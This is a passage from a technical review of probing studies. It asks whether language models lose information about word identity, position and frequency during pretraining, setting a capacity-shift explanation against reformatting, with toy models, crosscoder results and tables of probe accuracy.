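Inflection is a poor example of abstract structure, so the two curves don't clearly show a capacity shift in which networks keep grammar and drop surface detail. An "-ed" or a plural "-s" is visible on the word itself, and context matters mainly where one form has several uses, as when "walk" can be an infinitive or a present tense. If networks were discarding all surface information about words, inflection accuracy ought to fall too.

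The two tasks also differ enormously in difficulty. The inflection probe chooses among eight labels and the lexeme probe among thousands. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a probe gives every label a score. The scores of the wrong labels vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the score of the right label varies in the same way around a higher mean, δ. The probe is correct when the right label comes out on top. Now let the signal weaken a little, from δ = 5 to δ = 4:

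| Number of labels | Accuracy at δ = 5 | Accuracy at δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.98% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| 7,848 | 88% | 58% |

With two or eight labels, the change would be hard to see on a graph, but with 7,848, accuracy drops by 30 points because the correct label must score higher than thousands of others. Real probe scores are not independent, and the lexeme and inflection signals may differ in strength. But the example shows that the same slight weakening of both signals could produce a falling lexeme curve and a flat inflection curve, so the contrast between the curves isn't evidence that the network treats the two kinds of information differently.

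Scarce examples make the lexeme task even harder. Seventy per cent of the English corpus is about 38,000 words, which gives roughly five examples per lexeme, compared with nearly 5,000 per inflection category. In their error analysis, Li and Subramani found that probes did worse on rare forms, and that the effect was stronger for lexemes than for inflection. A probe with five examples of a word has to generalise from those contexts to all the others. If a network's vectors for a word vary more with context as training continues, the probe's accuracy would drop, even though a probe with 500 examples per word might do as well as before.

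An older task design avoids much of this. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) tested whether a sentence's vector reveals which words the sentence contains. They picked 1,000 words of middling frequency and sampled the same number of sentences for each, with every sentence containing exactly one of the words. The training set of 100,000 sentences gives about 100 examples per word. Their encoders were recurrent and convolutional networks, not language models, and took fixed, pretrained word vectors as input, so any loss of a word's identity happened in the encoder's own processing. Balanced classes with a hundred examples each would make a decline in probe accuracy across a language model's checkpoints much easier to interpret.

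Conneau and colleagues also tested a second surface feature, sentence length, grouped into six bins. A classifier given only the length scored 100% on the length task and 0.2% on the word task. The two features are almost unrelated, so a decline in probe accuracy for one gives no reason to expect a decline for the other.

A study of a two-label task found the kind of result the simple model would predict. Reblitz-Richardson probed OLMo-2 1B, a smaller model from the same family, every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000. The probe had to separate sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from sentences such as "She greeted the woman", using hidden states averaged over the whole sentence. There were 240 pairs of sentences, and the two sentences in each pair differed by one word. Accuracy averaged over the 16 layers reached about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed there through step 36,000.

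The label in this task is moral content, which is not a surface feature. But a single word is enough to identify the label, so the probe can succeed by recognising vocabulary, which is how Reblitz-Richardson describes its early success. Pairs that differed in a sentiment word became separable at about step 2,000. Pairs in which the moral difference depended on context (lying to protect a brother or to humiliate him) followed at about step 5,000, and pairs that differed in grammar at about step 6,000. So in this model, probes became able to detect the more structural distinctions while accuracy on the word-based one stayed at 95%.

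That is only weak evidence against a crude version of the capacity shift, in which each gain in structure comes with some loss of vocabulary. The simple model shows that a two-label probe near its maximum accuracy can hide a sizeable loss of signal. The 36,000 steps also cover only about 76 billion tokens, less than 4% of the 2.2 trillion used to train the finished model, which may be too few to show a decline as slow as the one Li and Subramani found.

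Accuracy at its ceiling can't show further improvement, so Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the hidden states and recorded how much it took to push accuracy below 60%. This noise tolerance kept changing after accuracy had levelled off, and in raw units it declined. However, hidden states differ in scale, and the same amount of noise disrupts small vectors more than large ones. Scaling the noise to the typical size of the activations at each layer largely removed the late decline. For this feature, then, neither measure gives good evidence of a loss during early training. Running the same noise test on a lexeme or token probe would be useful because it could distinguish a weakening signal from the effect of a large label set.

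### Position

Studies of position have found a decline in positional information across a model's layers rather than during training. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) used a small neural network as a probe to predict each token's absolute position (0 to 1,023) from the hidden states at every layer of several language models. One model had a learned vector for each position, and another had no positional encoding. In the model without positional encoding, the probe did no better than chance at the first layer, but it could predict position within four layers. By the middle of the network, it was about as accurate as in the model with learned position vectors. In the final layers, all the models lost a significant amount of positional information.

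*P-Transformer* (2022) reports a similar pattern for machine translation. Probes on the first three encoder layers recovered a word's absolute position with very high accuracy, in both a sentence-level and a document-level translation model. Probes on the document model's final encoder output recovered almost no information about position. In the same probing tasks on a medium-sized English–German dataset, however, the document model did preserve position. Depth alone therefore doesn't make position unreadable, and the training data seem to matter.

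These results don't show whether probe accuracy rises or falls during training. Position is probably readable to some extent before training, even in a model without positional encodings. In a language model, attention at position n can draw only on the first n tokens. An untrained attention layer weights them roughly equally, so its output is close to an average of n unrelated vectors, whose length shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. At position 400 it is about half as long as at position 100. A nonlinear probe could therefore read a rough position from that length in an untrained network. Training might then sharpen or blur this signal.

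Pythia uses rotary encodings, which act inside the attention computation and add no position vector to the residual stream. A Pythia model therefore has to compute absolute position itself, much like the model without encodings. If probe accuracy for position did change during training, the cause could be a change in how useful absolute position is for prediction rather than the network's capacity.

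### Frequency

Li and Subramani found that probes identify common words more reliably than rare ones, but this result doesn't show how well a probe could predict a word's frequency.

Identity accuracy sets a lower bound on frequency accuracy. If a probe names the current token correctly 80% of the time, looking up its guesses in a table of corpus frequencies gives the right frequency at least 80% of the time. Accuracy is higher if the wrong guesses tend to be words of similar frequency. If identity accuracy falls from 95% to 80% during training, frequency accuracy could fall too, stay the same or even rise.

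In the fully trained Pythia-6.9B, Li and Subramani's linear probe guesses lexemes well enough that looking up the frequency of each guess would give the right lexeme frequency for at least 84% of adjectives, 86% of nouns and 93% of verbs, averaged across layers. By then, the model's predictions have moved far from the unigram distribution. The current word's frequency can therefore be easy to recover from the hidden states even when the output fits word frequencies poorly. Only a frequency probe fitted across checkpoints could show whether it was even easier to recover at the start of training.

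The table below lists the measured changes and, for each, whether the comparison is across training or across depth.

| Feature | Model | Layers | Compared across | Direction of change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexeme | OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B | All | Training | Slow decline after an early peak | Li and Subramani |
| Inflection | OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B | All | Training | Flat and high | Li and Subramani |
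| Lexeme | Finished English models | All | Depth | Decline | Li and Subramani |
| Inflection | Finished English models | All | Depth | Roughly flat | Li and Subramani |
| Moral or neutral wording | OLMo-2 1B | Average of 16 | Training, to step 36,000 | Rise until about step 4,000, then flat | Reblitz-Richardson |
| Absolute position | Language model without positional encodings | All | Depth | Rise by the middle layers, then decline | *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* |
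| Absolute position | Document translation model | Encoder | Depth | Decline to almost nothing | *P-Transformer* |

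## Whether a shift of capacity would lower probe accuracy

The best argument that a capacity shift would lower probe accuracy is that the network has limited room for information. A hidden state has a fixed number of entries (4,096 in Pythia-6.9B), and the layers have a fixed number of weights. Early in training, a network lowers its loss fastest by learning which words are common and which words follow which. Further gains then have to come from longer context, such as the subject of a sentence twelve words back or a name from the previous paragraph, and information about this context takes up room in the hidden state. Keeping a word's identity there does not lower the loss once the prediction no longer depends on that identity. If there isn't room for both, training should favour the information about context, and a probe for the word's identity should get worse.

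Each step is plausible, but the argument can explain the lexeme curves only if the network at some point stops needing word identity and has no spare capacity.

### Does a better predictor need the current token less?

A bigram predictor needs the current token, unlike a unigram predictor. A predictor with longer context generally needs it too, since the current token is usually among the most informative parts of that context. A network that moves away from unigram predictions therefore needs token identity more than it did before, so the capacity argument can apply only to the later stage, when the network moves beyond bigrams.

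A made-up language with two tokens, *a* and *b*, shows what can happen at that stage. The next token is *a* with probability 0.9 if the last two tokens match and 0.1 if they differ. In a long text, the four pairs *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb* are equally common. Half of all tokens are *a*, so the unigram prediction is 50/50. The bigram prediction is also 50/50, because the token before an *a* is equally likely to be *a* or *b*, so the chance that another *a* follows is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5.

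A network that has learned the rule predicts 90/10 in one direction or the other. Its divergence from both n-gram models is

0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

and its loss has fallen from 1 bit to 0.47.

To make this prediction, the final hidden state needs to encode only whether the last two tokens were the same or different. This doesn't help identify the last token, because *aa* and *bb* are equally common, as are *ab* and *ba*. If the final state contained nothing else, a probe for the current token would do no better than chance.

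The earlier layers, however, have to represent token identity, because the network can't compare the last two tokens unless some layer has both. At the next position, attention has to fetch the current token again for the next comparison. While the network was still predicting 50/50, no layer had to represent the token. So as the predictions moved away from the n-gram models, the amount of token information required in the early layers rose from zero to one bit. Worse fit to low-order statistics therefore doesn't imply a general loss of token identity, and any loss should appear near the output.

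Even there, the network doesn't have to remove the token, whose embedding stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. If the final state has two entries, one can hold "same or different" and the other the token. The unembedding can ignore the second entry, so the loss is the same as if the token were gone. Only a final state with a single entry would lack room for both.

When a network trained on real text predicts exactly like a bigram model, its output distribution depends only on the current token. If no two tokens have the same distribution of successors, that output identifies the token, so the final state has to contain the token's identity. A network that uses longer context may not need to keep this information. A good one may put nearly all its probability on "Paris" both after "The capital of France is" and after "The Eiffel Tower is in central", and a final state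 that held only this prediction wouldn't show whether the last token was "is" or "central".

N-gram fit and token identity are therefore linked near the network's output. The final layer can drop token identity while the model predicts unigrams, must keep it while the model predicts bigrams, and can drop it again later. Li and Subramani observe that lexeme representations keep changing throughout training, particularly in the later layers of decoder-only models, which is where this link would operate. But the link comes from what the prediction depends on and would hold even in a network with unlimited capacity, so evidence for it isn't evidence of a capacity shortage.

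### Is the network short of room?

Token identity takes up little of a wide hidden state. Suppose a network gives each of 50,000 tokens a random direction within a block of 100 dimensions. For any one token, the most similar other token will typically have a cosine similarity of a little over 0.4 with it, compared with 1 for the token itself. A linear probe could therefore distinguish all the tokens, as long as other information mostly stayed out of that block. A hundred dimensions is 2.4% of a 4,096-entry hidden state, but 13% of one with 768 entries, the width of the smallest GPT-2. Even in a large model, identity uses some capacity, and training might still recover a little of it.

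An informal post, *toy transformers may represent belief state geometry*, tests more directly whether networks discard what they no longer need. The author trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which emit tokens as they move between unobserved states. A random "coin" influenced the process for a while and then stopped mattering. The author expected the network to drop the coin's value then, but it stayed in the residual stream long afterwards. Deleting the direction that carried the value sharply raised the loss while the coin still mattered, but made no difference to the predictions once it didn't.

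Narrowing the residual stream did not make the network drop the useless value either. The author suggests that attention could look the coin up again in the context. Networks lost these values only when the stream was narrow and held many expired coins at once, and they lost the oldest coins first.

The experiment compares finished networks of different widths and looks at old information within a sequence, so it is weak evidence about how one network changes over training. It is evidence against the idea that networks remove information just because it is useless, since these networks did so only when they were also short of capacity. The current token should also be easier to keep than an old coin, since the embedding puts it directly into the residual stream.

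For full-sized models, Li and Subramani counted how many principal components (directions ranked by how much the hidden states vary along them) are needed to cover 90% of the variance, which looks like a measure of used capacity. The middle layer of OLMo-2-7B needs 2,279 of 4,096. The middle layer of Pythia-6.9B needs only one, because a few entries have enormous values. If this count measured the room available for word identity, a linear probe should do far worse on Pythia, but it gets 86.5% of lexemes right in Pythia's middle layer and 75.5% in OLMo-2's. This is probably because variance is a poor measure of capacity, since directions with tiny variance can still carry a token's identity.

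A better test would be to add a term to the training loss that rewards every layer for keeping the current token readable, then measure how much the next-token loss rises. The rise should be noticeable if the network is short of capacity, and close to zero if token identity becomes less readable for some other reason.

### Features that fade and features that replace them

The work that comes closest to observing one set of features give way to another is by Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. They used a crosscoder, which builds on the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of vectors and describes each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. Each vector is a "feature" that is active on some tokens and inactive on the rest. A crosscoder does the same for many checkpoints together. It reads the hidden states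 for a token x at all the checkpoints, computes one shared list of feature activations f(x), and then reconstructs the hidden state at each checkpoint θ with a separate dictionary for that checkpoint:

reconstruction at θ = W_θ · f(x) + b_θ

The crosscoder is trained with a penalty that shrinks a feature's vector at model checkpoints where the feature doesn't help with reconstruction. The vector's length therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint.

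Ge and colleagues applied this to 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, mainly in the middle layers. They found two main groups of features. Some exist in the untrained network, drop suddenly and recover around step 128, then gradually decay. Others begin to form around step 1,000, and most of these then last for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

To test their interpretation of vector length, Ge and colleagues fitted a linear probe for each feature at each checkpoint of Pythia-160M to predict whether the feature was active. The probe's error and the vector's length had an average correlation of −0.87. So when an early feature's vector shrinks, a newly fitted linear probe also gets worse at detecting the feature. Apart from the lexeme curves, this is the nearest thing to a measured decline in decodability over training, although the labels come from the crosscoder rather than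 an independent list of words.

The paper also proposes a cause that closely resembles a capacity shift. Its measure of how much of the space a feature has to itself is

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where W_i is the feature's vector and Ŵ_i is the same vector scaled to length 1. A feature whose direction overlaps with no other has D = 1, and two equally strong features on the same direction have D = ½ each. The total over all features first fell and then rose around the turning point, and in Pythia-160M it eventually reached about 70% of the number of dimensions. Ge and colleagues suggest that the features from initialization are compressed to accommodate the new ones.

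The paper doesn't establish that the fading features are surface features. They probably are in some sense, because an untrained network's hidden states can reflect only which tokens are present and how they are arranged. But random weights encode this information arbitrarily. A network could replace its initial code for "walk" with a better one, and the old feature would fade while the word stayed just as readable. Also, most features in the first two layers of Pythia-160M do date from initialization. Ge and colleagues connect this with the single-token features common in early layers, and it agrees with the two-token example, where the early layers had to carry the token whatever happened in the top layers.

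The 70% figure also doesn't show whether the network was full. The corresponding share for Pythia-6.9B is smaller, which Ge and colleagues attribute to its smaller dictionary (32,768 features, against 98,304), so the share partly depends on how many features the crosscoder could find.

The dip at step 128 falls within the window, steps 64 to 256, in which Pythia's loss on text sampled from n-gram models reached its low. The old features were therefore weakest at about the time when the model fit low-order statistics best, and they recovered as that fit worsened. A capacity shift should produce the opposite pattern. A possible explanation is that a model close to unigram predictions gains little from the current token until it learns bigrams. The slow decay after the recovery is in the direction the capacity argument predicts.

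Ge and colleagues divide training into a statistical learning phase, in which the model mainly learns unigram and bigram distributions, and a feature learning phase, which begins around step 1,000. In the first phase, the divergences from both distributions quickly converge to low values, and the training loss approaches the entropies of those distributions. As written, their formulas compare the corpus frequencies with the network's predictions averaged over contexts, rather than with its prediction in each context. If that is how they calculated the divergences, we would expect them to converge to low values in a network that learns the low-order statistics and never loses them, even as its individual predictions move far from those statistics.

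Some of the features that form late also depend on token identity. The study found features in Pythia-6.9B that respond to the preceding token, mostly forming between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features, mostly forming between steps 10,000 and 100,000. An induction feature becomes active when a token A appears for the second time, and it helps to predict whatever followed A the first time. This requires the network to match the two tokens and retrieve the one that followed the first. This is higher-order structure, since the first A may be hundreds of tokens back, and it makes token identity more useful. The network is still forming these features while it is supposedly discarding information about token identity.

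More abstract features tend to peak later in training, but the tendency is weak. A language model rated 100 of the emergent features for complexity, from 1 for a single word or token to 5 for a theme that links diverse contexts. The ratings correlated at 0.31 with the training step at which the features peaked, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) also applies crosscoders to Pythia checkpoints and reports that features develop from detectors of specific tokens into detectors of whole groups, such as nouns derived from verbs. One feature responds to the word piece "-ans", as in "vans". Its effect on the model's output, expressed as shares across three checkpoints, was 0.53 at 1 billion training tokens, 0.33 at 4 billion and 0.15 at 286 billion. The later model relied less on this token detector, but its hidden state may still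 have contained the feature, because a hidden state can contain a feature that the rest of the network ignores, as with the expired coins.

### Components that change jobs

Capacity might also shift at the level of components, with an attention head that served one purpose gradually taking on another. There is some evidence for this from a model of 11.5 million parameters, trained on simple stories. Li and Sreedhar, in *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, followed a set of tests through training with five random seeds. On most of the lexical tests, which concern associations between tokens, the model behaved as if it had learned the association for good. Three of the eight structural tests rose to a peak somewhere between steps 180 and 2,130 and then collapsed in every seed:

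| Structural test | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| End of sentence | 74% | 24% |
| Continuation after a modal verb | 87% | 66% |
| Adjective order | 89% | 64% |

Li and Sreedhar then looked for the cause of the end-of-sentence collapse in two further seeds, comparing the peak checkpoint with the final one. Swapping hidden states between the two checkpoints (activation patching) suggested that the cause lay in the first three blocks of the network, with effects of 38 percentage points in one seed and 23 in the other, though the second effect is statistically weak (z = 1.83). They also removed attention heads one at a time and found a different critical head in each seed. Some heads helped on one test and hurt on another, which suggests that their function had changed, since general deterioration would have made them worse on every test.

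Li and Sreedhar call their tests probes, but their wording indicates that the tests are behavioural. They ask "which behaviors the model truly internalizes", and a test such as continuation after a modal verb scores what the model predicts next. A classifier trained on hidden states might have detected sentence endings just as accurately at the end of training as at the peak. The results therefore don't show whether the features became harder to decode.

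Li and Sreedhar's result is still relevant to the capacity argument because it is a plausible case of a network reassigning its parts. The losses were in structure while the lexical associations mostly held, which is the reverse of the trade the argument describes. The model is tiny, and Li and Sreedhar present the result as a source of hypotheses, without making claims about larger scales.

*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) also reports a conflict between two kinds of learning, in a network trained on synthetic text with known rules. Some tokens followed fixed bigram statistics, and others could be predicted only by copying from earlier in the sequence. The network learned the bigrams first and then developed an induction head, the mechanism that does the copying. Later in training, a conflict between an attention matrix and a feed-forward matrix slightly worsened the paper's probe scores.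 Those probes measure how well the weight matrices recall particular associations, so they differ from classifiers on hidden states, but the result shows that two parts of a network can interfere with each other even on a simple task.

A structure may also fade for reasons unrelated to capacity. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reviews cases in which a network acquires one solution and later replaces it with another. It notes that the switch is unsurprising if the later solution has a lower loss. It analyses one such transition in terms of Bayesian inference, which can favour a simple solution while data are scarce and a more accurate one once there is enough evidence for it. On this account, the network abandons the old solution because a better one has made it redundant, and a network twice as wide might abandon it too.

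### Timing

If learning higher-order structure pushes out word identity, lexeme accuracy should not fall until that learning begins. In Pythia, the early rise in loss on n-gram samples that Belrose and colleagues found ended by about step 1,024, within the first 1% of the 143,000-step run.

OLMo-2's first probed checkpoint comes too late to cover the corresponding stage. Li and Subramani probed Pythia-6.9B from step 1 to step 111,000, so their curves for that model span the turning point, but they don't say at which step lexeme accuracy begins to decline.

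If probe accuracy was already falling before step 100, it was falling while the model was still learning word frequencies and its fit to low-order statistics was improving, so the decline could not have started for the proposed reason. A sharp fall between steps 256 and 1,000 would best support the capacity argument. If most of the decline came between steps 1,000 and 111,000, it came after the most distinctive change in the model's n-gram behaviour was over.

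The capacity argument could still explain the last case if the pressure on capacity builds gradually. This is plausible because networks keep learning to use long contexts until late in training, as the token-level learning curves of Wang and colleagues show. But the argument would then predict only that two slow trends go in the expected directions, so the turning point would no longer test it.

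### Model size

Michaelov and colleagues report that larger models move further from low-order n-grams, and Li and Subramani found that large decoders keep higher lexeme accuracy in their deeper layers. The capacity argument could have predicted either higher or lower probe accuracy in larger models. If accuracy falls because a model has learned more higher-order structure, the largest models should have the lowest accuracy, but if it falls because a model lacks capacity, they should have the highest.

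The results so far seem to favour a lack of capacity as the explanation. Fit to low-order statistics and lexeme accuracy fall together during training, but across model sizes, the models with the worst fit have the best accuracy. An explanation based on a lack of capacity therefore can't also treat worsening fit as a sign that surface features are disappearing, at least not without taking model size into account.

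The size effect depends heavily on the probe. The table shows Li and Subramani's lexeme accuracies for English with a linear probe and a small neural network, three-quarters of the way through the layers of each finished model.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Linear probe | Neural-network probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 8 billion | 61.8% | 70.5% |
| GPT-2 Large | 708 million | 8 billion | 66.5% | 71.9% |
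| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 8 billion | 69.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 65.4% | 88.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.6 billion | 2 trillion | 79.2% | 81.2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 300 billion | 82.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 7.3 billion | 4 trillion | 80.8% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 18 trillion | 80.8% | 81.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 81.6% | 84.0% |

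The large models do clearly better with the linear probe, but with the neural network, the smaller Qwen model beats the larger one by 7 points and GPT-2 Small slightly outperforms Pythia-6.9B. Larger GPT-2 models still do better than smaller ones, but the gap between the smallest and largest shrinks from 7 points to 3.

The width of the hidden state is a likely reason for the difference. A linear probe has one weight per label for each entry of the hidden state, so it has 768 weights per lexeme for GPT-2 Small and 4,096 for Pythia-6.9B. With only about 38,000 training words, the extra weights give the probe many more ways to tell the words apart. The neural network probe passes everything through 64 hidden units, however wide the model is. But on the last layer of GPT-2 Small, it gets only 7.5% of lexemes right, compared with 53% for the linear probe, which looks more like a failed fit than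 a property of the hidden states.

From GPT-2 Small to Pythia-6.9B, the linear probe's lexeme accuracy at this depth rises by 21 points. Its accuracy on the control task, which uses random labels, rises by almost exactly as much, from 48% to 69%. The wider probe may be better at memorising, but the figures would be the same if the larger model kept words more distinct, so accuracy on random labels doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

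The models also differ in training data, and this confound works against the probe claim. If longer training makes lexemes harder for probes to identify, models trained on trillions of tokens should do worse than GPT-2, which was trained on about 8 billion. But the OLMo-2, Qwen and Llama models match or beat GPT-2 models of similar or smaller size with either probe, except that linear accuracy is lower in Qwen2.5-1.5B than in GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL. Differences between model families evidently outweigh any effect of training length. The models' tokenizers differ too. GPT-2's splits 42% of the test words into pieces, Llama's 36% and Gemma's 17%, and a split word is harder to identify from its last piece.

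The Pythia models offer a much cleaner comparison because they share a tokenizer and a corpus, and measurements of their n-gram fit already exist. The test would involve fitting lexeme or token probes to every model size at the same training steps, after projecting all hidden states to the same number of dimensions so that every probe had the same number of weights. If limited capacity causes the decline, probe accuracy should fall earliest and furthest in the smallest models.

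### Two curves that level off together

Suppose that someone measured both quantities in one model at five checkpoints and got these values:

| Checkpoint | Divergence from the bigram model (bits) | Lexeme accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The numbers are invented, but they have the expected shape. Their correlation is −0.99, which is not evidence of a causal link because any quantity that rises and levels off will correlate strongly with any that falls and levels off.

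A standard precaution is to correlate the changes between successive checkpoints instead of the values themselves, which usually removes a correlation caused only by a shared steady trend. Here the divergence changes by 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and the accuracy by −0.05, −0.04, −0.03 and −0.02, so the correlation is again −0.99. The precaution fails because both series change quickly at first and slowly later. Almost everything in a neural network does this during training, since the easiest gains come first and the learning rate usually shrinks. The training step, or anything else that slows down in the same way, could account for both curves.

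Extra random seeds would show how noisy the probe curves are and whether an early peak is real, but they would do little to identify causes. That requires runs in which the divergence grows at different rates, to see whether accuracy follows. The 14-, 70- and 160-million-parameter Pythia models have ten runs each, but the runs are nearly identical in this respect. Belrose and colleagues found that the seed hardly affected their curves, and Michaelov and colleagues found the same for correlations with n-grams. A 345-million-parameter GPT-2 run in Michaelov and colleagues' data may be more useful, because it has a single outlying checkpoint at step 256,000. If the model's n-gram fit jumped there and lexeme accuracy didn't, the two can't be tightly coupled.

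Controlled training would be much more informative, and much of the material for it already exists. Michaelov and colleagues trained transformer, Mamba and RWKV models in parallel, with six seeds per architecture and 73 checkpoints per run. The runs are short, at 4,000 steps, but they cover the stage at which the models move past unigrams and bigrams. Mamba and RWKV are especially interesting because they have to carry forward any information they will need later. *toy transformers may represent belief state geometry* proposes using a state-space model, the type to which Mamba belongs, because attention let its transformers recover information they hadn't stored.

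One could also vary the training text, training one model on ordinary text and another on text sampled from a bigram model of the same corpus. Words and pairs of words would occur at the same rates in both texts, but the second would have no higher-order structure to learn. If lexeme accuracy declined equally in both models, higher-order structure would not be the cause. A decline only in the model trained on ordinary text would support the capacity argument but not settle it, because a model of bigram text needs the current token for every prediction and might keep it for that reason alone. Repeating the comparison at several widths would separate the two explanations. If the network drops token identity because it lacks capacity, the gap in lexeme accuracy between the two models should shrink as the hidden state gets wider.

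## Reformatting: information that stays but becomes harder to read

Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, each +1 or −1. The first stores a bit b that a researcher wants to read. The second stores a fact about the context, k, which might be +1 inside a quotation and −1 outside one. A linear probe can read b from the first entry with perfect accuracy.

Later in training, the network stores b × k in the first entry and still stores k in the second. Now b is +1 if the two entries have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs. The hidden state still determines b exactly, because multiplying the entries gives b × k × k = b. But a linear probe drops to chance, even if researchers refit it. Its score is a weighted sum of the entries, so flipping both signs flips the score, while b stays the same. The states (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both mean b = +1, and the probe can get one of them right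 only by getting the other wrong. The same goes for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). (A probe that can also add a constant to its score can get three of the four states right, but never all four.)

A small neural network still reads b perfectly. It can compute

|first + second| − |first − second|

which is 2 when the signs match and −2 when they don't. A ReLU unit passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones, so two units make an absolute value, and four hidden units are enough for the whole formula.

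Linear probe accuracy falls from 100% to 50% here, although no information disappears. The reformatting hypothesis is that a similar but smaller effect explains the slow fall in lexeme accuracy during training.

### Rotation, rescaling and non-linear encoding

Different changes of format hurt different probes, and this narrows down what could have happened to the lexemes.

Training may rotate the whole space of hidden states, so that the direction for "walk" moves somewhere else. Later layers can adjust to the move, and the network's predictions need not change. If R is the rotation, w the probe's old weights for a label and h an old hidden state, a refitted probe can use the weights Rw. Then

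(Rw) · (Rh) = w · h

and every score is the same as before. A frozen probe keeps w, and after a quarter turn it reads a direction that has nothing to do with the word. A frozen probe therefore tends to do best at the checkpoint where researchers trained it. If they train it early, its accuracy falls over the rest of training, and if they train it late, the same set of hidden states can give a rising curve.

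Rescaling has nearly the opposite effect. If every hidden state shrinks to a tenth of its length, all of a frozen probe's scores shrink by the same factor, so the same label still has the highest score. A refitted probe needs weights ten times as large to produce the original scores. Ridge regression penalizes the squares of the weights, so shrinking the hidden states has the same effect as making the penalty a hundred times larger.

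| Change to the hidden states | Frozen linear probe | Refitted linear probe | Refitted non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Loses accuracy | Unaffected | Can adjust |
| Uniform shrinking | Unaffected | Loses accuracy if it has a strong penalty | Depends on how it is trained |
| Non-linear encoding | Loses accuracy | Loses accuracy | Can adjust if it is large enough |

Li and Subramani refitted their probes at every checkpoint, so rotation can't explain their lexeme curves. The ridge penalty doesn't change this, because a rotation leaves the size of the probe's weights unchanged.

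Rescaling is an unlikely explanation too. They set the penalty to 0.01 and had about 38,000 training words. In a direction where the hidden states vary with standard deviation σ, ridge regression shrinks the fitted weight by the factor

38,000 σ² / (38,000 σ² + 0.01)

This is close to 1 unless σ is tiny, and falls to one half only at σ ≈ 0.0005. The penalty is so weak that the probe is close to ordinary least squares, which gives the same predictions after any invertible linear change to the hidden states, including one that stretches some directions and squeezes others. So if reformatting explains the fall in lexeme accuracy, word identity must have become less linearly encoded during training.

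### Directions that depend on the context

The same-sign code is an extreme case. A more realistic possibility is that the direction for a word gradually comes to differ from one context to another. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study this kind of change mathematically. They consider a network that represents two binary properties, such as the shape and colour of an object. Let s be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. Leaving out noise and a constant, we can write the hidden state as

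h = s·a + c·d + s·c·e

where a, d and e are vectors. The difference between a square and a circle is 2(a + e) if both are red and 2(a − e) if both are blue. If a and e are at right angles, the cosine similarity between these two differences is

α = (‖a‖² − ‖e‖²) / (‖a‖² + ‖e‖²)

When e is zero, α is 1 and shape has the same direction in both colours. In the same-sign code, a is zero, so α is −1 and shape's direction reverses from one colour to the other.

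Yang and colleagues show how α affects a shape probe trained only on red objects and tested on blue ones. Its error rate is approximately

Φ(−α · ‖u‖ / 2σ)

where ‖u‖ is the distance between blue squares and blue circles, σ is the spread of the scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ‖u‖ = 4σ, the error is 2% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0. The squares and circles are equally far apart in all three cases.

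A probe trained on both colours would do better, because the contributions of e cancel in the averages and leave a. But a lexeme probe has only about five examples per word, which gives it few contexts to average over, so this kind of partial reformatting could lower its accuracy substantially.

The alignment between contexts changes during training. When Yang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on images of three-dimensional shapes, α changed non-monotonically and levelled off well below 1. They also found that non-linear activation functions weaken the alignment, and that removing these functions improved the transfer of linear probes in Gemma 4, a language model. Because their exact solutions are for small networks trained on labelled examples, they make it plausible that alignment normally declines during training, but don't show that this happens to word identity.

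### Token identity that fades and comes back

Comparing layers provides the best evidence that a language model can make a token hard to read without losing it. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* fitted token-identity probes, which match hidden states to the model's input embeddings, to Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two text-embedding models. On Wikipedia text, accuracy was high in the earliest layers, lowest around the middle of the network, partly recovered in later layers and fell again near the end.

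The recovery is informative because of causal attention, the rule that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Let x_t be the token at position t, and x_<t all the tokens before it. The hidden states at the earlier positions depend only on x_<t. They can't contain anything about x_t beyond what one could guess from the preceding text. So once x_<t is given, whatever the later layers compute at position t depends only on the state at position t in the middle layer. For a middle layer ℓ and a later layer m, this means

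I(x_t; state at t in layer m | x_<t) ≤ I(x_t; state at t in layer ℓ | x_<t)

With causal attention, the neighbours have no independent information about the current token, so the data-processing inequality holds here, though it doesn't usually hold for a single position. If the probe identifies the token better in a later layer than in a middle one, the middle state must have kept most of the information the probe uses later.

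Later layers may recover some information about the current token from context. The state at position t − 1 contains the model's prediction of x_t, and attention can bring this to position t, so a state that had lost "York" could get it back from the prediction after "New". But the predictability of the text limits how much this can help. If the best possible guess from the preceding tokens were right 40% of the time, context alone could never bring the probe's accuracy above 40%.

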